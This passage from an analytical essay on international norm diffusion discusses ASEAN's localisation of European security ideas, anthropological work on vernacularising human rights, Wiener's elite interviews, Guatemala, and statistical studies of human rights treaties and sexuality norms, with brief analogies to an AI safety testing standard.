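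The same pruning would do more damage to an AI safety standard whose purpose is outside testing. Governments could meet every year, publish voluntary statements and call the result a local version of the standard, even though no outsider had examined an AI system. ASEAN's guide to AI is also voluntary.

However, a strict forum may never have been an option, so it may be fairer to compare a weak forum with no forum. China would probably have stayed out of a forum with inspections, and the Chinese officials Johnston studied would then have had nowhere to learn to value such talks.

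ASEAN's leaders apparently changed their minds about whether a security forum could serve ASEAN, and the think tanks gave them reasons to. This counts as persuasion, but only about the means to their existing goals. Their views on sovereignty changed little, and very few of them came to accept the European belief that a state's treatment of its own citizens concerns its neighbours.

### Whether anyone can predict the fit

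A theory of localisation explains little if scholars decide that a norm fitted only after seeing people accept it. Some of Acharya's judgements avoid this problem because they rest on events that came before the norm was accepted or rejected. ASEAN's members openly disagreed about the neutrality zone before the forum existed, and Singapore had offered American forces the use of its bases in 1990. The admission of Burma, a year before the Manila meeting, showed how strong the norm of non-interference was.

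Acharya's judgement about insider proponents is harder to defend. He says that Ibrahim and Pitsuwan were local but that their inspiration and motivation were not local enough. But cooperative security also came from abroad, and ASEAN-ISIS had developed it with Western scholars. If flexible engagement had succeeded, Pitsuwan, a serving foreign minister from a founding member, would have looked like a model insider. To avoid judging insider status by the outcome, researchers would have to ask officials before a debate begins which people they trust.

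Local norms may be too unsettled to compare with foreign ones. Martel and Glas (2022), in *The contested meaning-making of diplomatic norms*, dispute the usual view that the "ASEAN Way" is a fixed set of norms. They describe it as a rhetorical commonplace, a familiar phrase that diplomats use as a resource. Pitsuwan's attempt to redefine interference suggests that the meaning of non-interference was also contested, since he and his opponents all claimed to uphold it. On this view, part of the participants' argument is about whether a foreign norm fits, so an outsider cannot settle that beforehand by reading ASEAN's documents.

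In 2004 Acharya wrote that Asian organisations were unlikely to acquire Europe's legalistic features any time soon. Three years later, ASEAN's leaders signed a Charter that gave the association legal personality and promised a human rights body, so at least on paper ASEAN had begun to look more like the European Union.

### Indonesia and the ASEAN Charter

In *The Indonesian Way*, the German political scientist Jürgen Rüland studies how Indonesians argued about the Charter. He uses interviews, speeches and newspaper articles to compare the government's arguments with those of legislators, academics, journalists, business people and non-governmental organisations. Indonesia had become a democracy after President Suharto resigned in May 1998, and its government pushed harder for European-style reforms than any other member government did.

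Nearly all of these groups localised the European ideas, but in different ways. The government combined democracy and human rights with a preference for non-binding rules, the country's ambition to lead the region, and an older "organicist" view of society as a single body whose parts should work in harmony. Non-governmental organisations wanted ordinary people to have a say in regional decisions, and borrowed from Latin America and Africa as well as from Europe. Some academics supported a regional human rights body on principle, while others hoped reform would make ASEAN more efficient as China and India grew stronger. Large exporters welcomed more open markets, but most smaller firms that sold at home did not.

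These findings largely support Acharya's forecast, because the ideas behind the European forms remained quite different from Europe's. They also complicate his theory, because a single country contained several sets of prior beliefs, whereas he writes about those of a region. The groups that held these beliefs competed over which foreign ideas to adopt and how to use them.

Rüland finds that from 2009 most Indonesian groups, except civil society, dropped many of the liberal values they had associated with European integration. At the time, Indonesia was quarrelling with Malaysia over their maritime border, and a free trade agreement between ASEAN and China worried Indonesian producers. The groups' retreat from these values casts doubt on Acharya's expectation that localised norms last because local people chose them. The Indonesians had freely chosen these ideas and fitted them to their own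 traditions, but most still gave them up when their country's sovereignty seemed to be at stake.

### The responsibility to protect

In 2005 governments at a UN summit agreed on the "responsibility to protect", under which each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and other states should help it do so. If a state fails, the others should take timely and decisive action, with military force as a last resort. ASEAN's members joined the agreement, but in *The Responsibility to Protect in Southeast Asia*, Caballero-Anthony describes caution and even hostility in the region towards the provision for military force, and doubts about whether the norm was relevant there.

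In *The Responsibility to Protect Norm in Southeast Asia* (2012), David Capie rejected as a myth some scholars' view that the region was localising the norm. Capie found few signs that local actors were borrowing the norm and reworking it. Outsiders were its main advocates, and they reworked it themselves by stressing consent and help with building capacity. The norm had no champion among the region's governments and no well-connected champion in its civil society. Governments chose "à la carte", accepting whatever suited or did not threaten them and ignoring or quietly resisting the rest.

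*R2P beyond the West* reaches the opposite conclusion for East Asia as a whole, arguing that states there reinterpreted the "responsibility to protect" to make it consistent with non-interference, and that this helps explain why mass atrocities have declined. But much of the decline came before 2001, when an international commission coined the phrase. Governments may have stopped mass killing for their own reasons, in which case the foreign norm matched what they were already doing.

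Capie's test is better because it depends on who reworked the norm, which researchers can check. If they judge only by the result, they will find localisation wherever a government accepts part of a norm. His test also poses a problem for Acharya, since Evans, an outsider, had started to adapt the European proposal before ASEAN adopted it. But ASEAN-ISIS then took over that work, whereas nobody in the region did the same for the responsibility to protect.

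Attitudes to sovereignty in the region can nevertheless change quickly. Capie reports in *Norm Diffusion Theories and Changing Peacekeeping Norms in Southeast Asia* that within about six years, most ASEAN states went from being reluctant even to discuss joint peace operations to discussing peacekeeping regularly in regional meetings. This change may have been easier because peacekeepers normally deploy only with the host government's consent.

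### When weaker states make the norms

Localisation starts with a foreign norm. Acharya's *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders* (2011) added another process, norm subsidiarity, in which local actors create their own rules to protect their autonomy from more powerful states that dominate, neglect or abuse them. His example is Third World leaders' opposition to Cold War alliances, above all the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, which the United States and its partners founded in 1954. Only two Southeast Asian countries, Thailand and the Philippines, joined.

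The following year, leaders from Asia and Africa met at Bandung in Indonesia. Their final statement condemned interference in other countries' affairs and asked governments not to let collective defence serve the particular interests of the great powers. In *Who Are the Norm Makers?*, Acharya (2014) uses the conference to argue that scholars' idea of who makes norms is too narrow.

Non-interference shows how localisation and subsidiarity can occur together. The rule comes from the system of sovereign states that developed in Europe, so it was once a foreign norm in Southeast Asia too. Governments there adopted it and used it against their former colonisers. By the 1990s they were defending it as their own against Western proposals, with good reason, since few Western governments had applied it to them consistently.

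Norms of this kind can also spread beyond the region. The United States and its allies speak of a "free and open Indo-Pacific", which many in Asia hear as a slogan against China. In *Localization and mimetic adoption in norm diffusion*, Putra (2023) examines ASEAN's official statements from 2010 to 2021 and finds that its members replaced this language with the more neutral "amity and cooperation", which they then promoted to their partners outside the region. He attributes part of the new phrase's spread to imitation, as governments repeated it to be seen as members of the community. Those governments were responding to social pressure rather than persuasion, even though the pressure came from weaker states.

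Regional norms can protect a state's autonomy without protecting its people. Maulana and Newman (2022), in *Contesting the 'Responsibility to Protect' in Southeast Asia*, study how the region's governments responded to the atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar and the killings in the Philippine "war on drugs". Officials and other elites answered international criticism by saying that ASEAN already had its own principles for dealing with abuses, which reflected the region's history and political culture. Maulana and Newman see this as a genuine dispute about norms, not just a refusal, but find that governments also used it to justify doing little. The Rohingya had no part in writing ASEAN's principles, and Myanmar did not recognise most of them as citizens.

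## Evidence from fieldwork on how norms are translated and disputed

Acharya's evidence is mostly about ministers, diplomats and scholars. Anthropologists have studied how norms reach women's shelters, village courts and campaign offices, where someone has to explain to a particular woman what a UN treaty has to do with her.

The best known of these anthropologists is Sally Engle Merry, who used the term vernacularisation for restating an international norm in terms that people in a particular place already use. For *Human Rights and Gender Violence* (2006) she sat in on UN meetings and did fieldwork in Fiji, Hong Kong, India, China and the United States. Vernacularisation is close to Acharya's localisation, but Merry looked at the individuals who do it, mostly activists, lawyers and social workers who know both the UN's documents and their neighbours' complaints and translate between them.

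### What go-betweens change

In the New Territories, the rural part of Hong Kong, British colonial law had preserved a Chinese custom under which only men inherited land. In the early 1990s some women there complained that male relatives had broken their duties to the family by turning them out of their homes after their fathers died. Women's groups and a few legislators helped them present these events as sex discrimination, and the legislature changed the law in 1994. Merry and Rachel Stern, who studied the campaign, found that the women learned to speak of equality in public without giving up their older view that their relatives had wronged them.

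It is doubtful that much persuasion took place. The women had wanted their homes back before they heard about discrimination, and the go-betweens gave them another reason, one that many people in the city already accepted. The male village leaders, who were the ones with an opposing worldview, called the reform an attack on Chinese tradition and were outvoted without being persuaded.

According to Merry, go-betweens mainly change how a norm is presented and whom it is meant to help. They use local stories and images, and adapt their work to the police, courts and welfare offices that exist. Where brides move in with the husband's family, a programme for battered wives may also have to cover women abused by their in-laws. In parts of India, women run their own courts, which hear complaints about violence and dowry in the style of village councils. The go-betweens do not change the central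 idea that a woman has a right to safety, which her family may not bargain away and which the state must protect.

Merry also studied whether battered women in Hilo, Hawaii, came to think of themselves as having rights. Many did so only tentatively. They were more likely to continue if the police and judges took their complaints seriously, and they tended to draw back if officials ignored them. These women needed a good explanation of their rights and also evidence that someone would act on them.

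### The cost of fitting in

Merry and the sociologist Peggy Levitt compared women's groups in Peru, China, India and New York City. Their article *Vernacularization on the Ground* (2009) reports that groups in all four places reworked ideas of women's rights, and that the changes varied with the type of organisation and local history.

They describe a "resonance dilemma". A version of women's rights that resembles what people already believe is easier to accept, but it also gives them less reason to change. Suppose a group can tell a thousand husbands either that a good head of the family doesn't hit his wife or that his wife is entitled to leave him. Perhaps 700 would accept the first message and 100 the second. But many of the 700 would have agreed before hearing it, and the message leaves them in charge. The 100 would have accepted that their wives can decide whether to stay. Counting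 how many people accept a norm can therefore make the weaker version look more successful.

Merry thought that human rights are useful partly because they are unfamiliar, and would lose their power to challenge anyone if they fit completely with local ideas. The go-betweens she studied try to avoid this by changing the presentation while keeping the central idea. This works only if the audience notices the central idea. A husband who has agreed to be a good head of the family may feel deceived when his wife leaves him, and will then be harder to convince of anything else.

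Levitt and Merry also describe an "advocacy dilemma", which comes from the difference between human rights as law and human rights as the cause of a social movement. A group trying to mobilise its neighbours can be freer with a treaty's wording, but it has to stick to that wording if it wants a court's support. The United States has never ratified the UN's convention on discrimination against women, so American activists have little treaty law to use. In *Law From Below*, Merry, Levitt and colleagues found that human rights could still be an important political resource for activists in New York, but in a diffuse way, far from the formal legal system.

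People can also adopt the language of human rights to express their identity. After the street occupations of 2014, many people in Hong Kong spoke of human rights as setting their city apart from the rest of China. Citing human rights law to them seemed out of place, because they were not thinking of rights as law. They valued the norm, but partly as a mark of belonging, which is closer to social pressure than to persuasion.

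The researchers had anticipated the resonance dilemma. Grantome, a website that lists research grants, has an abstract for what appears to be the same project, with Nigeria as a planned site and no American one. It already proposes that local movements negotiate a compromise between global and local ideas, and that rights must match existing views of duty, religion and the state to win acceptance. Because the researchers were looking for compromises, finding them is weaker evidence than if they had expected something else.

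Fieldworkers can learn things that other researchers miss, such as which words a go-between drops when she talks to a village elder and what she says when he objects. They can show what a norm means to people and how it comes to mean that, but not how common any of this is. Levitt and Merry studied groups that already worked with women's rights, so groups that had rejected such rights or never heard of them could not appear in the results. Random selection would help only a little with so few groups. If one group in five never reworks a norm, a random sample of twelve would still include no such group about 7% of the time.

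### The same norm in London, Berlin and Brussels

Women's groups explain norms to people who had no part in writing them. The German political scientist Antje Wiener asked whether even politically active elites in closely allied countries understand the same norms the same way.

*The Dual Quality of Norms and Governance beyond the State* (Wiener 2007) criticises research on arguing, including Risse's, for treating a norm as settled once the negotiators have accepted it. If people at home then disagree, researchers treat this as a misfit and ask how to persuade them, but rarely ask whether the norm itself ought to change. In Wiener's view, the dispute over a norm's meaning often starts only when it reaches people who did not take part in the negotiations.

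Wiener (2009), in *Enacting meaning-in-use*, argues that people interpret a norm in light of their own experience and carry this "normative baggage" into every meeting. Governments that have signed the same treaty against torture, for instance, may still disagree about whether it allows exceptions in special circumstances. Members of a committee can argue until they share an understanding of human rights, but their agreement holds only for that committee, and the argument has to start again elsewhere. Wiener expects disputes to grow when a norm moves away from the institutions that used to give it meaning, and to grow further in a crisis, when people have little time to work out what others mean. If she is right, Deitelhoff's "islands of persuasion" have a serious limitation, because negotiators who changed their minds still have to deal with colleagues at home who did not.

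Wiener tested this with 53 interviews, summarised in *Demokratischer Konstitutionalismus jenseits des Staates* (2007). She spoke to officials, politicians, journalists, academics and lobbyists: 20 in Berlin, 13 in London, and ten Germans and ten Britons in Brussels. They discussed the EU's open borders, its enlargement and its proposed constitution. Interviewees remained anonymous. Wiener encouraged spontaneous reactions because prepared expert answers tend to repeat the official text. She then picked out keywords and compared what each group associated with norms such as citizenship, democracy and the rule of law.

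She compared the answers with four expectations from earlier research.

| Expectation | Prediction | What Wiener found |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal states that belong to the same organisations share their norms | Elites everywhere read the norms alike | The London and Berlin groups differed throughout |
| Elites assimilate to one another before the rest of society does | Elites converge across borders | No general convergence |
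| National identity shapes how people see Europe | Britons and Germans differ wherever they live | No division by nationality in Brussels |
| Meaning comes from regular dealings with other people | People who interact often converge | Readings in Brussels were more diffuse, with only pockets of agreement |

The last expectation is closest to Wiener's own theory, but her results only partly support it. Working in Brussels seems to have blurred national differences without producing a common reading of the norms. She concludes that more international contact can mean more dispute, as long as most people's lives remain national.

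The interviews are too few to support such a general conclusion. In a group of ten, each person is 10% of the result, so one unusual Briton could create a pattern. People who move to Brussels may also have held views that were less national before they went, in which case the move did not change them. And someone who calls EU enlargement expensive is judging a policy, which may reveal little about what democracy means to her. Even if the results are correct, diffuse readings might make conflict less likely, since people with no fixed view have less to defend.

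Still, Britain and Germany were unlikely to differ much, since both were wealthy democracies that had belonged to the same organisations for decades. If their elites read basic norms differently, common institutions don't guarantee a common meaning, and governments with less in common should not assume that they have one. But the two governments had worked together throughout that time, so people can evidently cooperate despite many such differences.

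Wiener also expects moral disputes to be most common over broad norms such as human rights, less common over principles such as transparency, and rarest over specific procedures such as voting rules. She deduces this from how specific each type is, not from a count of disputes. Procedures can still cause bitter disputes for non-moral reasons, as with the voting rule that the climate convention never adopted.

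### Guatemala

Merry and Wiener say more about how people receive a norm than about how its promoters respond. The political scientist Lisbeth Zimmermann studied both in Guatemala, where the UN and foreign donors promoted the rule of law after a civil war that ended in 1996. Her book *Global Norms with a Local Face* (2017) follows three projects: children's rights, public access to government information, and an international commission against impunity.

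In 1996 Guatemala's Congress passed a children's code based on the UN convention. Conservative and evangelical groups objected that it would undermine parents, and Congress repeatedly delayed putting it into effect. In 2003 Congress passed a compromise law instead, which still protected children's rights but gave more weight to the family.

The commission changed even more. Guatemalan human rights groups had asked for international help against clandestine armed groups that were attacking them, so the demand was partly local from the start. In 2004 the government and the UN agreed on a commission that could itself prosecute suspects. The country's Constitutional Court objected because the constitution reserved that power for the national prosecutor. A new agreement in 2006 created a commission that could investigate and take part in cases, but Guatemalan prosecutors remained in charge.

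This compromise was fairly effective. In 2015 President Otto Pérez Molina resigned after the commission and the national prosecutors accused him of leading a customs fraud. Guatemala had kept the outside checks, which ASEAN dropped when it adapted the European security model. But the commission was still vulnerable to the people it investigated. It closed in 2019 after President Jimmy Morales, whose campaign finances it had examined, refused to renew its mandate.

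Zimmermann finds that disputes inside Guatemala changed the approach of the outside promoters, which in turn affected the resulting norms. Local actors had less room to adapt a norm when international standards were precise. This suggests another reading of Wiener's claim that specific rules provoke fewer moral disputes. People may find such rules uncontroversial, but the promoters may also have left little open for discussion, in which case the lack of dispute is weak evidence of agreement.

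Guatemala is one small country that received a lot of attention from donors and the UN. A larger state that needed neither could probably change a foreign norm more, or ignore it, without outsiders having much chance to respond.

### Disputing a norm or its application

The Guatemalan court objected to one way of prosecuting powerful criminals, without claiming that they should go free. Some opponents of the children's code went further and doubted that children should have such rights against their parents at all. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann distinguish these two kinds of dispute in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020). In a dispute over application, people accept a norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there. In a dispute over validity, they disagree about whether it should be a norm in the first place.

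In the earlier example, governments C and L disputed the rule's application when they disagreed about the word "release". A third government would be disputing the rule's validity if it said outsiders have no business testing a country's AI systems.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann conclude that widespread disputes over a norm's validity are likely to weaken it, whereas disputes over its application can strengthen it. People who argue that a case is an exception have to acknowledge the rule, and settling the case makes the rule clearer. Disputes over application do not have this effect if they never end or if they spread until people question the norm itself. People may argue about a norm constantly because they all expect to live by it, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of the norm's strength.

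The two kinds of objection are hard to tell apart in practice, because a government that rejects a popular norm has good reason to say that it only objects to how others apply it. In 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department wrote that physical pain had to be as intense as that of organ failure or death to count as torture. They did not deny that torture was forbidden, but if everyone had adopted their definition, the ban would have covered very little. The opposite happened in ASEAN in 1998, when Pitsuwan claimed only to be clarifying non-interference and his colleagues took this as an attack on the principle.

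Researchers have to classify a dispute before they know how it ended, as with Acharya's insider proponents. It also helps to measure the norm's strength separately. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann propose checking whether governments still endorse the norm, obey it, write it into their laws and object when others break it. For the torture ban, these measures gave mixed results. American interrogators broke it, but other governments protested, the Justice Department withdrew the memo in 2004, and Congress banned cruel treatment of detainees the following year.

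Wiener also values disputes on democratic grounds. Drawing on the philosopher James Tully, she argues that rules are democratic only if the people who live under them can challenge and amend them, so a norm that nobody may dispute would be less legitimate. Her argument is compatible with Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's, because a dispute over a norm's validity can be legitimate and still destroy the norm. For example, campaigners against slavery legitimately disputed and destroyed a norm that many governments had accepted.

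### Who speaks for local culture

In New York in January 2002, Fiji's assistant minister for women presented the country's first report to the UN committee that monitors the women's convention. Goodale's *Locating Rights, Envisioning Law Between the Global and the Local* describes the trouble caused by a section on *bulubulu*, a village reconciliation ceremony, and its use in rape cases. Political misunderstandings and a surge of Fijian nationalism soon obscured the finer points of the practice.

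Merry followed the same dispute in Fiji. In *bulubulu*, the offender's side apologises and offers a gift, traditionally a whale's tooth, to restore peace between the families. The ceremony is used for many kinds of quarrel. Fijian women's activists objected to its use to keep rape cases out of court or win lighter sentences, since a family could accept the apology whatever the victim wanted. The committee saw *bulubulu* as a harmful custom, while nationalists in Fiji took criticism of it as an attack on Fijian culture. The activists' objection was narrower and easier to act on, because courts could disregard the apology in rape cases and otherwise leave the ceremony alone.

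Merry's more general answer to governments that defend themselves by appealing to culture is that people who share a culture argue about its rules and change them. She thought UN officials who described culture as an obstacle to women's rights made the same mistake as nationalists by treating it as fixed, and so overlooked local women who were using parts of their own culture to demand change.

Rulers can also use culture as an excuse. In 1973 King Sobhuza II of Swaziland, now Eswatini, repealed the country's constitution, complaining that it had let in political practices alien to the Swazi way of life, and banned political parties. An opposition party had won its first seats in parliament the year before. The timing suggests that he was protecting his power, though he may also have believed what he said. Outsiders cannot be sure of a ruler's motives, but they can check who gains from the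 appeal to culture and whether people who share that culture are free to contradict it. Sobhuza gained from the ban, and it left Swazis less free to dispute his account of their culture.

The go-betweens may not speak for local people either. They are often better educated than those they help, and many depend on foreign donors for their salaries. If donors are paying for work on domestic violence, a group may set aside a land dispute that its members care about more. A norm can therefore look local because a local person presents it, even though someone abroad chose the subject and limited what she could change. Donors may also suspect the go-between of weakening the norm, and villagers may suspect her of working for foreigners.

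Zimmermann thinks that promoters who try to be sensitive to local context can miss this problem, because they still decide which local wishes to respect. She would rather let people debate a norm through their own democratic institutions and decide what to do with it, even if the promoters dislike the result. Wiener similarly holds that everyone a norm affects should have equal access to disputes about what it means.

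Both proposals would have given the activists in Fiji a better hearing. But both assume that ordinary people should have a say in public decisions, which is itself a norm that some governments reject. In Swaziland, promoters who asked for an open debate about foreign norms would first have had to persuade the king to lift his ban on parties.

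## Evidence from cross-national statistics

To test whether cultural distance usually slows the spread of a norm, researchers compare the policies of most of the world's countries over several decades. Fieldwork in a handful of places cannot show such a general pattern, but it provides much more detail. Cross-national data can show that Ghana ratified the Convention against Torture in 2000, but not what its ministers thought of the treaty.

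### How researchers estimate influence

To test whether countries copy others that share their religion, a researcher can record whether each country has a certain policy each year, along with its income, its political system and anything else that might affect adoption. She also records the share of countries with the same majority religion that had the policy the year before. If countries adopt the policy sooner when that share is high, and the other differences don't account for it, she has an estimate of how much countries that share a religion influence each other.

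As an invented example, a country might have a 5% chance of adopting the policy in any year when a quarter of the countries that share its religion have it, and an 8% chance when three-quarters do. If those shares stayed the same for ten years, the country's chance of adopting the policy in that time would be 40% in the first case and 57% in the second.

The weak point of cross-national statistics is the list of other differences between countries that they control for. Fabrizio Gilardi's *Transnational diffusion* defines diffusion as a process in which actors' choices depend on one another, and distinguishes it from the convergence that may result. Countries can also converge independently if the same thing happens to all of them.

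In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland all decided to leave the Ottawa treaty on landmines. All five border Russia and had watched it invade Ukraine, so each had a reason to leave regardless of what the others did. A researcher whose data included borders but not fear of Russia would miss this shared reason and conclude that countries copy their neighbours. The five probably did influence each other too, since the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states jointly recommended leaving in March, and Finland announced its own plan two weeks later. The dates alone can't show how much each cause contributed.

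Most researchers partly correct for this problem by making a separate allowance for each year. This removes the effect of events that hit every country at once, such as a world recession, but not the effect of events that hit only one group of similar countries.

### Shared religion and economic policy

The best-known evidence that cultural similarity helps policies spread comes from economics. In *The Globalization of Liberalization* (2004), the political scientists Beth Simmons and Zachary Elkins studied when governments between 1967 and 1996 lifted or reimposed controls on foreign exchange and the movement of money. To measure the influence of shared religion, they calculated for each country the average policy of all other countries with the same dominant religion. A government was more likely to liberalise if these countries had liberal policies, and also if its competitors for foreign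 investment did. Simmons and Elkins call the religious effect channelled learning, meaning that governments look for suitable models among countries they consider similar to themselves.

Religion's influence here is surprising, since no major religion has much doctrine on exchange rates. Religion may affect which countries a government watches rather than whether a policy fits its beliefs. If so, the finding is weaker evidence for the importance of shared worldviews than it first seems. Someone promoting a policy would need an example from a country that the government regards as a peer, but would not need to present the policy in religious terms.

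The measure is also crude. It counts Poland and the Philippines as peers because both are mostly Catholic. Countries with the same religion often also share a region, trading partners or a colonial past. Several Muslim-majority countries depend on oil exports, for example, so a fall in the oil price could push their economic policies in the same direction without any of them learning from another.

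Simmons later co-edited *The Global Diffusion of Markets and Democracy* (2008), a set of studies on how such policies spread. In its conclusion, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons report strong support for competition and emulation but not for rational learning, in which governments infer a policy's effects from other countries' results. They think this kind of learning requires more information and better inference than governments can manage. Competition matters most where investors can see how a policy affects their returns, as with taxes. A government that cuts taxes to keep investors may still think the cut is a bad idea, so competition is not persuasion. Emulation is harder to classify, because a trusted country's example is a kind of reason, though a weak one.

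### Keeping company in organisations

In one respect, human rights are a harder test of cultural influence than economic policy, because few people feel that capital controls are part of who they are. Brian Greenhill's *The Company You Keep* (2010) examined whether countries come to treat their citizens more as their partners in international organisations do. It covered 137 countries between 1982 and 2000, according to The Journalist's Resource, a website that explains research to reporters. Greenhill calculated the average human rights record of each country's fellow members and found that countries tended to move towards that average. His *Norm Transmission in International Organizations* (2012) adds that the convergence remains strong even without the organisations most directly concerned with human rights.

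A body that manages fish stocks has no role in telling its members not to torture people, but their officials meet there for years and may pick up one another's ideas of normal conduct. If so, membership could also make a country more repressive when most of its partners are, because it would be moving towards a worse average.

Greenhill distinguishes coercion from socialisation but counts social pressure as socialisation, so a statistical link between members' human rights records does not show whether officials were persuaded or only embarrassed. Countries also do not join organisations at random. Many join the same ones as their neighbours, and between 1982 and 2000 dictatorships fell in much of Latin America and Eastern Europe, so neighbours' records could have improved together without any influence from the organisations. Excluding human rights organisations from the analysis does not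 remove this problem, because the same neighbours also belong to the trade organisations.

### Empty promises

Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer find in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation* that states with very bad records sign and ratify human rights treaties at rates similar to those with good ones. If governments ratified out of conviction, the worst abusers should instead be the slowest to ratify.

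Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, examined what governments did after ratifying human rights treaties. They counted how many of six core UN treaties each of 153 states had ratified between 1976 and 1999. They also scored each state's use of murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment from 1 (systematic) to 5 (rare), relying mainly on the US State Department's annual reports. Guatemala, for example, had ratified all six treaties by 1992, but its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

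After allowing for income, trade, democracy, population and past repression, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that states party to more treaties were *more* repressive. States whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations, such as Amnesty International, were less repressive. The table gives the estimated chance of "widespread" repression, the middle of the five levels, in an otherwise average state.

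| Type of state | No treaties | All six treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, no links to such organisations | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy, strong links | 14% | 26% |
| Autocracy, no links | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy, strong links | 24% | 37% |

Some researchers describe a "paradox of empty promises" in human rights treaties. Governments ratify to look respectable, and they face no punishment under the treaties if they break their word. A government may even use its new respectability as cover for further abuse. But as more governments endorse human rights in principle, campaigners find it easier to shame violators, including those that never ratified.

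The evidence that treaties do harm is weak. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui control for each year separately, the estimated effect of treaties falls by half and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. That calculation also leaves out past repression, so the year controls may not explain the whole drop. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether ratifying encouraged repression or merely failed to stop governments that were already becoming more brutal. Their figures do show that ratifying brought no visible improvement.

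The benefit of links to campaign organisations remains after the same check, but cause and effect could run the other way. Repressive governments often stop their citizens from joining such organisations, so a country may have few links because it is repressive.

### When the observers look harder

A government's record can also seem to get worse when observers examine it more closely. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui tested for this by drawing fifteen states at random and measuring the State Department's passages on torture three years before and three years after each state ratified the Convention against Torture. They found no systematic increase in reporting.

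Their own data suggest otherwise. Of the fourteen states in the sample that had ratified, eleven had a longer passage in the American reports afterwards, and the average length rose from about 256 words to about 551. The passage grew for all eight states whose repression score was the same before and after, so worse abuse does not explain the increase. American officials may have written longer reports about every country over time, whether or not it had ratified. But if they were finding and recording more abuse each year, a state could improve and still receive the same score.

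Fariss (2017) argues in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* that monitors have come to expect more of governments over time, which hides real improvements. Once he corrects for this change, states that ratify human rights treaties have better records than those that don't, and the result holds across several measures of those records.

So whether the main result is positive or negative depends on how one reads the State Department's reports. Fariss's correction needs a fixed standard to detect the drift, and it relies partly on records of mass killing, which is harder to overlook than beatings in a police cell. In 2018 David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected that these records produce most of the apparent improvement. Mass killing could become rarer while torture continued as before. Even if Fariss is right, governments that already treated their citizens better may have been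 more willing to ratify, though the similar ratification rates that Hafner-Burton and colleagues found make this less likely to be the whole explanation.

### Treaties as tools for citizens

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons argues that researchers should expect a treaty's effect to vary from country to country. On her account, ratification puts a right on the political agenda, gives lawyers something to cite in court and encourages people to organise. Whether people organise depends on what they stand to gain and on their chance of success.

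Simmons finds that the Convention against Torture reduced torture mainly in countries that had some experience of democracy without being stable democracies. This fits the idea that people pursue a treaty's benefits when the gain multiplied by the chance of getting it is large enough. On an invented scale from 0 to 1, citizens of a secure democracy, where the police rarely torture anyone, might gain only 0.1 but have a 90% chance of getting it, which gives 0.09. Citizens of a harsh dictatorship might gain 0.9 with a 5% chance, which gives 0.045, so few people in either country will try to get it. In a country between the two, a gain of 0.6 with a 50% chance gives 0.3.

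Studies that average over all countries would tend to miss such an effect. Simmons also tries to correct for the fact that governments choose whether to ratify. This correction requires a factor that affects ratification and has no other connection with torture, and critics can always question whether the chosen factor meets that condition.

Simmons, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui all credit campaigners rather than governments. Their narrower disagreement is about whether a government's ratification gives campaigners in that country anything beyond the general prestige of human rights. Simmons thinks it does, because a court can enforce a promise that the government has made.

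This can work without anyone persuading the government, and Simmons says her argument is not mainly about persuasion or socialisation. The citizens who go to court already want the police to stop torturing people, and the treaty helps them make ministers comply. Whether the government shares a worldview with the treaty's foreign promoters therefore matters less than whether someone in the country wants the norm and is free to use it. People are least free to do so in dictatorships, where worldviews are likely to be furthest apart.

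### When promoting a norm strengthens the opposition

Unlike a treaty that some governments simply ignore, norms about sexuality face organised opposition. At the UN General Assembly in December 2008, 66 states backed a statement against violence and discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity, and almost as many backed a statement opposing it. In 2011 the Human Rights Council passed its first resolution on the subject by 23 votes to 19. In 2016 it appointed an independent expert, again by a narrow majority, and it has renewed the mandate three times, most recently in 2025.

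Jonathan Symons and Dennis Altman use this case in *International norm polarization* (2015) to challenge the idea that a contested norm will eventually either cascade or fail. When two groups of states promote opposite norms, social pressure works inside each group. A government in one camp gains esteem from its peers by protecting gay people, while a government in the other gains esteem by refusing to. Further promotion by Western governments can then raise the reward for resisting, because it makes refusal a more visible act of independence. (Individuals can react to foreign pressure in a similar way.)

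*World Society Divided* (2018), by Markus Hadler and Symons, compares states' policies on sexual minorities with public attitudes. Countries have diverged on both, with some becoming more liberal and others less so. This contradicts sociologists who expected countries to converge on common models. The match between laws and attitudes does not show which came first. Politicians may be following voters, or they may have taught voters to see the issue as a matter of national loyalty.

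The opposition also spreads from country to country. Kristopher Velasco's *Transnational Backlash and the Deinstitutionalization of Liberal Norms* (2023) links weaker protection for sexual minorities to the growth of conservative networks that work across borders much as human rights campaigners do. In 2013 Russia banned what it called propaganda for non-traditional sexual relations among minors, and Hungary, Kyrgyzstan, Georgia and Bulgaria have since passed similar laws. Kyrgyzstan is mostly Muslim, while the others are mostly Christian but of different denominations, so the norm has crossed religious boundaries that one might expect to slow it down.

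Culture does not determine which side a country takes, either. Botswana and Uganda are both mostly Christian, and both inherited laws against gay sex from British rule. Botswana's High Court struck its law down in 2019, in a case brought by a student. He needed a court willing to rule against the government, as Simmons's theory would predict, but he did not need most voters or legislators to agree with him. Uganda adopted a much harsher law in 2023, with the death penalty for some offences. Burkina Faso, which had no such law, made homosexual acts a crime in September 2025 under a military government that had built much of its appeal on defying France.

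### Norms that crossed the same divides

The UN adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1989, and by 2001 it had 191 parties, according to Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui. The Convention against Torture, adopted in 1984, had 124. Many governments that now oppose each other over sexuality joined the children's convention within a few years of one another, although they hardly agreed about families.

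The wording of the Convention on the Rights of the Child made it easier for governments to join. Islamic law in many countries does not recognise adoption, so the convention lists *kafalah*, an Islamic form of guardianship, as one way to care for a child without parents. Its rules on adoption apply only where a country permits adoption. Governments could also enter reservations, as Saudi Arabia did for any article that conflicted with Islamic law. A government could therefore accept the parts it liked, as ASEAN did with European ideas about security, and no group of states gained much standing among its allies by staying out.

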